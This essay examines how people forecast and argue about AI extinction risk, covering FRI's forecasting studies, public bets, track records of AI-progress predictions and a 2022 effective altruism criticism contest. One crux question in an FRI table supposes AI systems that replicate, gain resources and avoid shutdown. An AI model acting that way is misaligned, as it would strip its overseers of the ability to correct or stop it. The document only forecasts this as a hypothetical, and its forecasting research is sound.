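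People who disagree that much about the near future will soon find out who is right. Lasting disputes are more likely between people who expect similar things in the short run, or who would interpret the same events differently. In FRI's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term progress in AI but still disagreed about extinction. Double crux should therefore work better for Priya and Daniel's three-month delay than for the question of whether humanity will survive to 2100.

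### The cruxes that FRI found

Rosenberg and colleagues turned the best ideas into forecasting questions. Most of the forecasts took about ten minutes each, and a few took about an hour. These are the median answers to some of the questions, all about events by 2030:

| Event | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / doesn't | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / doesn't |
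|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
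| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not be consistent with each other the way one person's would be. The last row is a useful negative result, because people often argue about whether AI will speed up economic growth, yet the answer would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk on either side.

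The question about evaluators narrowed the expected gap between the sides the most. The pair of participants with the median VOD started 22.7 percentage points apart, and would be 30.3 points apart after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no". Their combined estimate put the chance of a "yes" at 22 per cent, so on average the gap should shrink by about one point, or about 5 per cent on the logarithmic measure. Nadia and Tom's 39 per cent is far above any figure FRI found for a typical pair.

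A "yes" requires METR (an organisation formerly called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar project to conclude that leading models have shown all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. This could happen at any time before the deadline of 31 December 2030. Most of the expected convergence depends on a "no", which can't come until the deadline. A "no" would mean that years of progress had passed without the dangers the concerned group feared, so its members would worry less.

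Nobody knows how well people can predict their own changes of mind, and the project gives some reason to doubt that they do it well. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response. When FRI asked the concerned group to spend ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters, their median estimate was that such disasters would raise the risk to 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on it, the median fell to 17 per cent, below their starting point. With only 11 people on each side, many of the rankings could be due to chance.

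### Whom each side would believe

Apart from a question about economic growth that ran to 2070, each group would have learned most from finding out whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, and for the sceptics they were superforecasters. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from the alignment researchers changing their minds. One sceptic explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

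The question about alignment researchers was also the most divisive. If those researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would move towards the sceptics. But both sides thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned group would become more worried while the sceptics stayed where they were. For the pair with the median VOD, the gap was expected to grow by about 10 per cent.

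Using Deutsch and Gerard's distinction, Rosenberg and colleagues think the influence is more likely informational than normative: if people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something important, which is a good reason to listen to them. But the study didn't separate the two kinds of influence, and the result is worrying even if the researchers are right. If everyone in a group is waiting for trusted colleagues to move first, a doubt can stay private for a long time, as in an information cascade. An outsider who finds a real flaw may also have to persuade one of those colleagues before anyone else takes notice.

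*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later described the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", but the project worked fairly well as a way of finding out why people disagree. It cast doubt on two reasonable explanations: that the sceptics hadn't heard the arguments, and that the two sides disagreed about whether powerful AI was possible this century.

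### A public talk that moved newcomers

An evening event at Harvard in March 2026 moved opinions far more than FRI's eight weeks did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

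About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. But 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Of those who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, and the people who moved most were those who had known least:

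| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' figure rests on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that experts became less worried. The broader pattern still fits FRI's results: people who already know the arguments tend to keep their views, whether they spend an hour or eight weeks on them. FRI's participants had also committed to forecasts and defended them in writing, while many people at Harvard may have been forming a view for the first time.

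The Harvard study is much weaker evidence about good debate than about persuasion. It had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just heard someone argue that AI may kill everyone may feel some pressure to give a higher number, even in an anonymous survey. Nobody in the advertised discussion defended the opposite view as their own. Kestin's counterarguments were closer to assigned dissent, which was much less effective than sincere dissent at making people think again in Nemeth's experiments.

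People's confidence also rose, most of all among those who had known only a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as further evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. But an audience would probably respond the same way if it had heard one side argued more persuasively than the other. Repeating the event with a committed sceptic on stage, and surveying the audience again some months later, would help distinguish these explanations.

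## Bets and forecasts about AI

Kestin and Soares had no way to check whether people at Harvard meant the numbers they gave. Survey respondents lose nothing by answering "80 per cent" without believing it. Rationalists often respond to a confident claim by offering to bet on it. People who can't find an opponent can publish a forecast for others to score later.

### How a bet can protect a dissenter

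Suppose Maya thinks a new AI system has a 30 per cent chance of passing a difficult medical exam this year, while her nine colleagues all say 10 per cent. In a discussion, they outnumber her. If she offers to bet, they must first agree on the exam, score and date, so nobody can reinterpret the claim afterwards. A colleague who has scoffed at her view then has to risk money or sound less certain. The bet also leaves a dated record, so if the system passes, her colleagues can't claim they expected it all along.

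Maya and a colleague could bet by trading a ticket that pays $100 if the system passes. Maya values the ticket at $30 and her colleague values it at $10, so if she buys it from him for $20, each expects to gain $10, although only one of them will. More generally, let p be the buyer's probability that the system will pass, s the seller's probability, and q the price per dollar of payout. For each dollar of payout, the buyer expects to gain p − q and the seller expects to gain q − s. Both amounts are positive when q is between s and p.

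A dissenter can bet on her view without persuading anyone or being liked. She needs only one person willing to bet against her, and the more people disagree with her, the more opponents she can choose from.

The odds have to suit both sides, though. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern Branwen complains that Long Bets, a site for public bets that benefit charity, allows only equal stakes, which fixes the ticket's price at $50. Someone who is certain of an event can't bet with someone who thinks it is 60 per cent likely, because both would want to buy. Maya and her colleagues couldn't bet with each other either, because they would all want to sell.

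### Betting on the end of the world

These sums hold only if both people will be alive to collect. In an ordinary bet on human extinction, the pessimist can only lose, because nobody would be left to pay if humanity died out.

Bryan Caplan, who proposed the ideological Turing test, solved this problem by paying first. In January 2017, he announced in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't aligned with human values has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if flesh-and-blood people are still living on the planet's surface by then, or if someone deliberately destroys the world with an AI under their control.

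The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5 per cent a year, and because the bet adjusts for inflation, this is a real interest rate. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent.

If someone can earn a real return of r a year, $200 in 2030 is worth $200/(1 + r)^13 to them in 2017, and they have to pay it only if the world survives. They should therefore take the $100 if they think the chance of doom is higher than 1 − (1 + r)^13/2.

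| Real return available elsewhere | Chance of doom at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone with high-interest credit-card debt should take Caplan's money even if they are sure the world will survive, but someone who can borrow at a real rate of 2 per cent should turn it down even if they are nearly sure of doom. A loan would also give them $100 now, but they would repay $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and if the world ended they would repay nothing in either case.

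Yudkowsky required Caplan to say in the announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning public bets, so the interest rate probably wasn't his motive. The public record of the bet can only count against Yudkowsky, because nobody will be left to acknowledge it if he is right.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a second bet of the same kind, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. That would double his money in under four years, a return of more than 19 per cent a year. Colbourn's acceptance is therefore better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's was, although $250 is also a small amount to pay to draw attention to a cause.

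Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their own view seriously. This argument has some force against people who are almost certain of doom by 2030, but much less against someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent, since they would have an 80 per cent chance of having to repay the debt. People who hope to prevent the disaster also have better uses for money than a spending spree.

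A pessimist about AI can more easily bet on something that would happen while people are still alive to pay. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky stands to win $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. He would win, for example, if world output at least quadrupled. Karnofsky agreed to let Caplan judge whether the conditions have plausibly been met, which requires considerable trust in an opponent.

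### The mathematics olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's conversation with Paul Christiano in 2021 led to a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the terms. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be good enough to win a gold medal. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem lower, at 4 per cent, because an AI with four attempts might win gold by getting an easy set of problems.

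Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money, only "1 bit of epistemic credit", which is a factor of two. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's after an AI won gold. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have moved slightly towards Christiano, by a factor of 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1. Someone who first thought Christiano three times as likely to be right would still favour him by 3 to 2 after he lost the bet.

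Even updating by a factor of two may be too much. When a commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had never worked on getting computers to prove theorems, and he thought the result would be weak evidence about their real dispute, which was whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed the result. But *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty that year. The five the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. This looks like the lucky draw Christiano had worried about.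 Several systems got full marks a year later, but the bet covered only contests up to 2025.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a better question to bet on. Yudkowsky had named several things he thought were likelier in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first, which was another form of Caplan's problem.

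Even the question they settled on was ambiguous. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, about five months after that year's contest. On the page of a betting market about the same event, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the market to follow the narrower definition. The ambiguity ultimately made no difference, but a gold-standard performance in October would have left them arguing awkwardly over the bet.

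It also isn't clear whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was the dissenter. One commenter believed most people in deep learning would go even higher than 16 per cent. Christiano guessed most AI academics would take the lower side, but he was uneasy about the bet and wished Yudkowsky had held the more contrarian view. A bet between two people compares only those two, so Yudkowsky gained credit over Christiano for a forecast that may have been more cautious than the field's.

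Before the result of his bet was known, Christiano wrote down how it might change his forecasts. He said an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Anyone can now ask him whether it did. Most bets come with no such statement, so they oblige the loser to pay but don't oblige anyone to listen to the winner. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong user describes making a similar bet with Michael Vassar, who asked how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating".

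### Whether payment makes people more honest

The case for betting assumes that people sometimes say things they don't believe and will stop if it costs them money. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this on American voters in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats were more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. Either the two sides believed different things, or they were using the survey to show support for their party.

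To find out, the researchers paid some people small sums for correct answers, and also paid for "don't know" answers. Without the second payment, people who don't know the answer lose nothing by guessing in their party's favour. The payments sharply narrowed the gap between the parties, which suggests that much of it was cheerleading or partisan guesswork.

People in AI safety could be cheerleading too. Someone might give a high probability of doom to sound loyal to the cause, or a low one to sound sensible, and a bet would discourage both. But Bullock and colleagues could reward right answers because they asked about facts they could look up. In the eyewitness experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, payment increased conformity when the task was hard. Copying the group can seem like the safest way to get the money when people don't know the answer.

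Deutsch and Gerard's theatre tickets went to whole groups. A bet at least avoids that problem, because the two people who make it are on opposite sides.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's first tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accuracy on a much larger scale. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast dozens of events, some as far off as 2100, and worked in teams that exchanged written arguments.

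*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so it tried bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Organisers can score those predictions immediately. But they are an odd thing to reward if the aim is to protect dissent, because they measure how well someone knows the crowd's opinion, which may be wrong. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of every kind of risk.

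These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI. Four months of argument hardly changed this, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives to persuade others.

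Participants gave some mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then typically waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had often changed their mind in conversation, but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. In addition, 19 per cent of the superforecasters and 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out.

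Better conversations might therefore have helped, but when FRI's later project gave 22 people regular video calls, their views changed very little. Karger and colleagues suggest instead that the participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on long-range questions, where they could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

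That last finding matters because people who overestimate how alarmed others are may raise their own estimates to fit in, or keep quiet about lower ones. Around 42 per cent of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so many specialists may have judged general opinion by an unusually worried group of friends.

### Percentages, odds and anchors

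FRI also asked members of the public about extinction by 2100, and their answers varied greatly with how it asked. When people gave a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they gave odds in the form "one in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as a death by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

A commenter on FRI's announcement saw this as strong evidence of anchoring, people's tendency to start from numbers they have just seen. People who see percentages think of numbers between 1 and 99, while people who see lottery-sized odds think in millions. The commenter wondered whether experts gave high estimates of AI risk only because they were asked for percentages.

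An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team but thought it had probably affected the tournament's regular participants less. The employee reasoned that most specialists already had views about these risks and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If using odds reduced the superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold, people would still read the results very differently.

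Another commenter suspected that the examples, rather than the switch from percentages to odds, had caused most of the effect, and offered a small bet on it. An experiment could test this by giving some people percentages with unlikely examples, such as a 0.0003 per cent chance of dying from lightning, and others odds with common examples, such as one in two for a coin toss. Until someone runs it on specialists, a 3 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction is better evidence that a person is worried than of how worried they are.

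Wording also caused trouble in FRI's later panel on AI progress. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Critics pointed out that these are different, because if progress turns out to be unmistakably rapid, nearly everyone will choose "rapid", however unlikely it had seemed beforehand. FRI agreed and reworded its report, a small change but a clear example of outside criticism leading to a correction.

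### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the IMO:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
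|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the IMO by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad alone, the specialists' forecast did better by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the factors for all four results gives about 65 to 1, which shows why Christiano wanted "a bigger portfolio of bets". But that figure is far too high, because multiplying is only valid if the results are independent. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who failed to predict that improvement was likely to be wrong about all of them.

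The specialists had no such advantage overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse than either the specialists or the superforecasters.

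Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. FRI points out that the questions suited these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts this way works only if opinions in the group vary, which is a practical reason to want independent forecasts from people who disagree.

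FRI had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy score and their estimate of any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. So neither sceptics nor worried specialists can use a good short-term record, even one that includes foreseeing the progress in AI, to dismiss the other side's arguments about extinction.

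### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI analysed answers from the 421 participants, most of whom came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction. If a shared outlook distorts people's judgement of AI, the distortion should show up in the forecasts of a group like this.

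| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
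| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, though the one for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score to 24 per cent around the time of the survey. These enthusiasts' revenue forecasts were too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But the companies' revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

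They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. Some expected fears about jobs and safety to make AI a leading national concern within a year, but it remained a very minor one. One would expect this error from people who spend a lot of time with others who share their worries.

In the survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 judged AI progress about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

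In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, looked back over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who expected these leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

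Todd had made the same mistake despite being more bullish than most. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent in September. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and since nobody knew whether that would last, he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realised that on such tests a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

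AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict this kind of progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

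Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario AI 2027. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

### What the record implies about conformity

People in AI safety have mostly underestimated near-term AI progress, and outsiders have mostly done worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as many suspect, people in AI safety had talked each other into expecting powerful AI too soon. The superforecasters, few of whom had any connection with effective altruism, missed by more than the specialists did. The AI Digest's worried readers were close on most of the tests but greatly underestimated revenue.

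This is good evidence against one version of the groupthink charge, but it doesn't show that people reached their views independently. A group that copies a few well-informed members will forecast well for as long as those members do. The people who repeated Demis Hassabis's prediction in 2018 did well this way. Unexpectedly fast progress also favors anyone who tends to predict fast progress, even for bad reasons, whereas two or three slow years would have made the superforecasters look right.

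Social pressure may have made some forecasts too cautious. In August 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten predictions that its author had made that January. Milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than the author had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. Yet in January several people whose views the author respected had said the predictions were probably too bullish. Their advice was reasonable at the time. But a forecaster who hears it from enough respected friends will tend to make the next forecast more cautious, and the friends will then take that forecast as agreement.

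People inside the companies also underestimated AI progress. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, recalls thinking in his first week at the company that a gold medal in 2025 was "really unlikely".

The forecasting record is much less useful to someone who disagrees about extinction, or about whether a particular safety project is worth funding. Nobody has scored those beliefs, and FRI found that neither side was more accurate on the questions it could score. A group might therefore be right to trust its members' forecasts of test results but wrong about what those results mean for human survival, and its track record would not show the mistake.

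FRI will be able to score more of the tournament's questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who don't. This would be a better test than the first three years could provide.

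## The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest

In 2022 a group of effective altruists ran a contest that paid for criticism of their own movement. A funder can pay people to look for mistakes in the reasoning behind a belief even when nobody can score the belief itself, such as the belief that a project deserves its funding. The judges explained what they liked and disliked about nearly every winner, and one of the criticised organisations replied in detail, so we can see what some of the criticism led to.

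### How the contest worked

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) announced the contest on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, through a programme that let chosen people give away some of the fund's money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which employed Vaintrob, helped organise the contest.

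Vaintrob and the other organisers thought good criticism was in short supply because it often brings its author little reward. An unprofitable company eventually goes out of business, but a charity can keep raising money whether or not it does much good. The organisers also worried that members of a growing movement would defer too much to each other, and that people underestimated how sceptical others privately were.

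They asked the judges to consider how far each entry made them "change my mind about something important", which could just mean becoming much more or less confident. They also listed seven virtues that the judges would look for:

- **Critical:** the author questions some part of EA's theory or practice, even if they end up agreeing with it.
- **Important:** the issue matters for the movement's ability to do good.
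- **Constructive and action-relevant:** where possible, the author recommends a specific and realistic change.
- **Transparent and legible:** the author explains their expertise, confidence and evidence, and makes the argument easy to dispute.
- **Aware:** the author deals with replies that people have already made.
- **Novel:** the author has a new argument or a new way of presenting an old one.
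- **Focused:** the author concentrates on a few arguments about particular texts, choices or claims.

Entries didn't need to meet all seven criteria. The organisers were willing to pay for a careful check that found nothing wrong, and they wanted to hear whether effective altruism was too cautious or conventional as well as whether it was too reckless or strange. However, they cautioned entrants against criticising the actions of specific individuals or questioning their motives.

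Most of the 13 original judges worked for EA organisations or had close links with them. Several were CEA employees, and one was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Judges could withdraw from judging an entry if they had a conflict of interest, and no judge could veto a winner.

Entrants could also name up to three people who most needed to hear their criticism, and the organisers promised to pass it on where possible. This gave critics from outside the movement a way to reach powerful people, but those people didn't have to reply.

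### Who won

The contest attracted 341 submissions. The organisers disqualified about 45, mostly because they had been written too early, and about 60 became finalists. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, fewer than 2.5 per submission, so an entry's chances must have depended partly on who happened to read it. Some honourable mentions had only two scores.

| Prize | Entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Top prizes: Alex Bates ($25,000 for two entries), Jennifer Lin ($20,000), Lukas Gloor ($20,000) | 4 | $65,000 |
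| Second prizes of $5,000 | 7 | $35,000 |
| Honourable mentions of $1,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| All prizes | 31 | $120,000 |

The organisers had also said they might award $100,000 for work that looked likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment in effective altruism", but nobody won it.

Bates rebuilt the model that GiveWell uses to estimate how much good charities do per dollar. He mainly criticised GiveWell for putting single best guesses into the model and omitting the uncertainty analysis that health economists do routinely. An outside expert told the judges that replicating such a model was tedious and often thankless, and called Bates's work a gift to GiveWell. But the judges weren't sure that any of GiveWell's recommendations should change.

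Gloor's entry was much more abstract. It dealt with population ethics, which concerns choices that affect who will exist. Philosophers usually approach the subject by asking which possible world is objectively best. Gloor proposed starting with a minimal morality of not being a jerk, which everyone must follow, and leaving people considerable freedom to decide what to care about beyond that. One judge thought anyone who took this seriously would end up with a very different idea of what it means to do good.

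The second prizes included reviews of CEA and of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. Nuño Sempere won another for a review of the $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. He estimated that this spending had done less good than its grants for global health and development.

### The AI entries

Jennifer Lin reviewed Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, known as "biological anchors". Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and then estimated when someone could afford it. One comparison was with all the computation evolution did in producing human intelligence. This is supposed to give a rough upper limit, because if every cleverer method failed, researchers with that much computing power could in principle repeat evolution's search.

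Lin objected that computing power isn't enough for such a search. Researchers would also have to specify a set of algorithms that includes a suitable one and that they can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that. If so, the upper limit may not hold.

Lin also gave reasons to doubt that the AI methods of the time would scale up to human-level intelligence. She based part of this argument on mathematical work on feedforward networks, a very simple kind of neural network. A commenter gave the example that a network trained only on sums below 100 won't learn to add 99 and 1, but objected that other kinds of network were far more capable. Lin agreed and replied that she hadn't claimed to show that those would fail. She had wanted to rebut one argument for optimism, which relies on a theorem that feedforward networks can approximate almost any function. Another reader searched Cotra's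 report for that argument and couldn't find it.

Lin's review had its clearest documented effect on one of the judges, who became less convinced by the evolutionary comparison as a reason to expect transformative AI by 2100. The contest paid for changed minds, so that counts as a success by its own standard, but the judges had no way to check later whether the changes were improvements. People in AI safety went on to underestimate AI progress, so a review that made them expect transformative AI later may have moved them in the wrong direction. Lin could still be right that Cotra's argument was flawed, even if its conclusion was true.

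Haydn Belfield won a second prize for an essay on arms races. He described how the physicist Leo Szilard and the nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, both well-meaning, came to believe that their side was in a desperate race. Belfield feared that people working on AI safety would one day convince themselves of the same thing and help to build something dangerous. The judges liked the historical examples but found his recommendations vague, and they couldn't tell how many people in the field already understood the point. This kind of criticism is hard to follow up because it is a warning about a decision people haven't yet faced.

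### What GiveWell changed

The contest's best-documented effect came from an entry that received an honourable mention. McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, examined GiveWell's estimate of how much children benefit from treatment for intestinal worms. GiveWell assumed that treatment raised people's incomes by the same proportion throughout 40 years of working life, but in the main study, in Kenya, this increase seemed to shrink over time. McGuire and colleagues argued that accounting for the decline would lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 60 to 70 per cent.

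Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, agreed that GiveWell had given the decline too little weight, but thought the critics had exaggerated its importance. They had made the effect decline from its average over all the surveys, but if it does decline, it must have started above that average. Cohen expected to reduce the estimate by 10 to 30 per cent. If GiveWell had made this change in 2019, it would have recommended $2–8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. McGuire later accepted that Cohen's starting point was reasonable and corrected the original post.

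In 2023 Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, settled on a reduction of 10 per cent. GiveWell had compared two ways of reading the Kenyan surveys:

| | Measured effect on log income | GiveWell's estimate of the true rise in income | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effect, measured imprecisely | 0.109 on average | 1.4% throughout | 0.115 |
| Declining effect | 0.23, 0.19 and 0.07 after 10, 15 and 20 years | 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%, then falling further | 0.093 |

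Cohen gave each reading equal weight. The average of 0.115 and 0.093 is 0.104, which is about 10 per cent below the old figure.

The measured effect fell by more than two thirds in ten years, but GiveWell's estimate hardly changed because GiveWell had given the measurements little weight from the start. Before seeing the study, its researchers would have expected income to rise by about 1 per cent, and they raised that figure only slightly because the data were so noisy. Cohen illustrated the principle with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher expects an effect of 0.5, give or take 0.25, and a study finds 10, give or take 1. The researcher's margin of error is a quarter of the study's, so the expected figure gets 16 times the weight, and the combined estimate is (16 × 0.5 + 10)/17, or about 1.1. If the study had found 5 instead, the estimate would be about 0.8, which is only 28 per cent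 lower.

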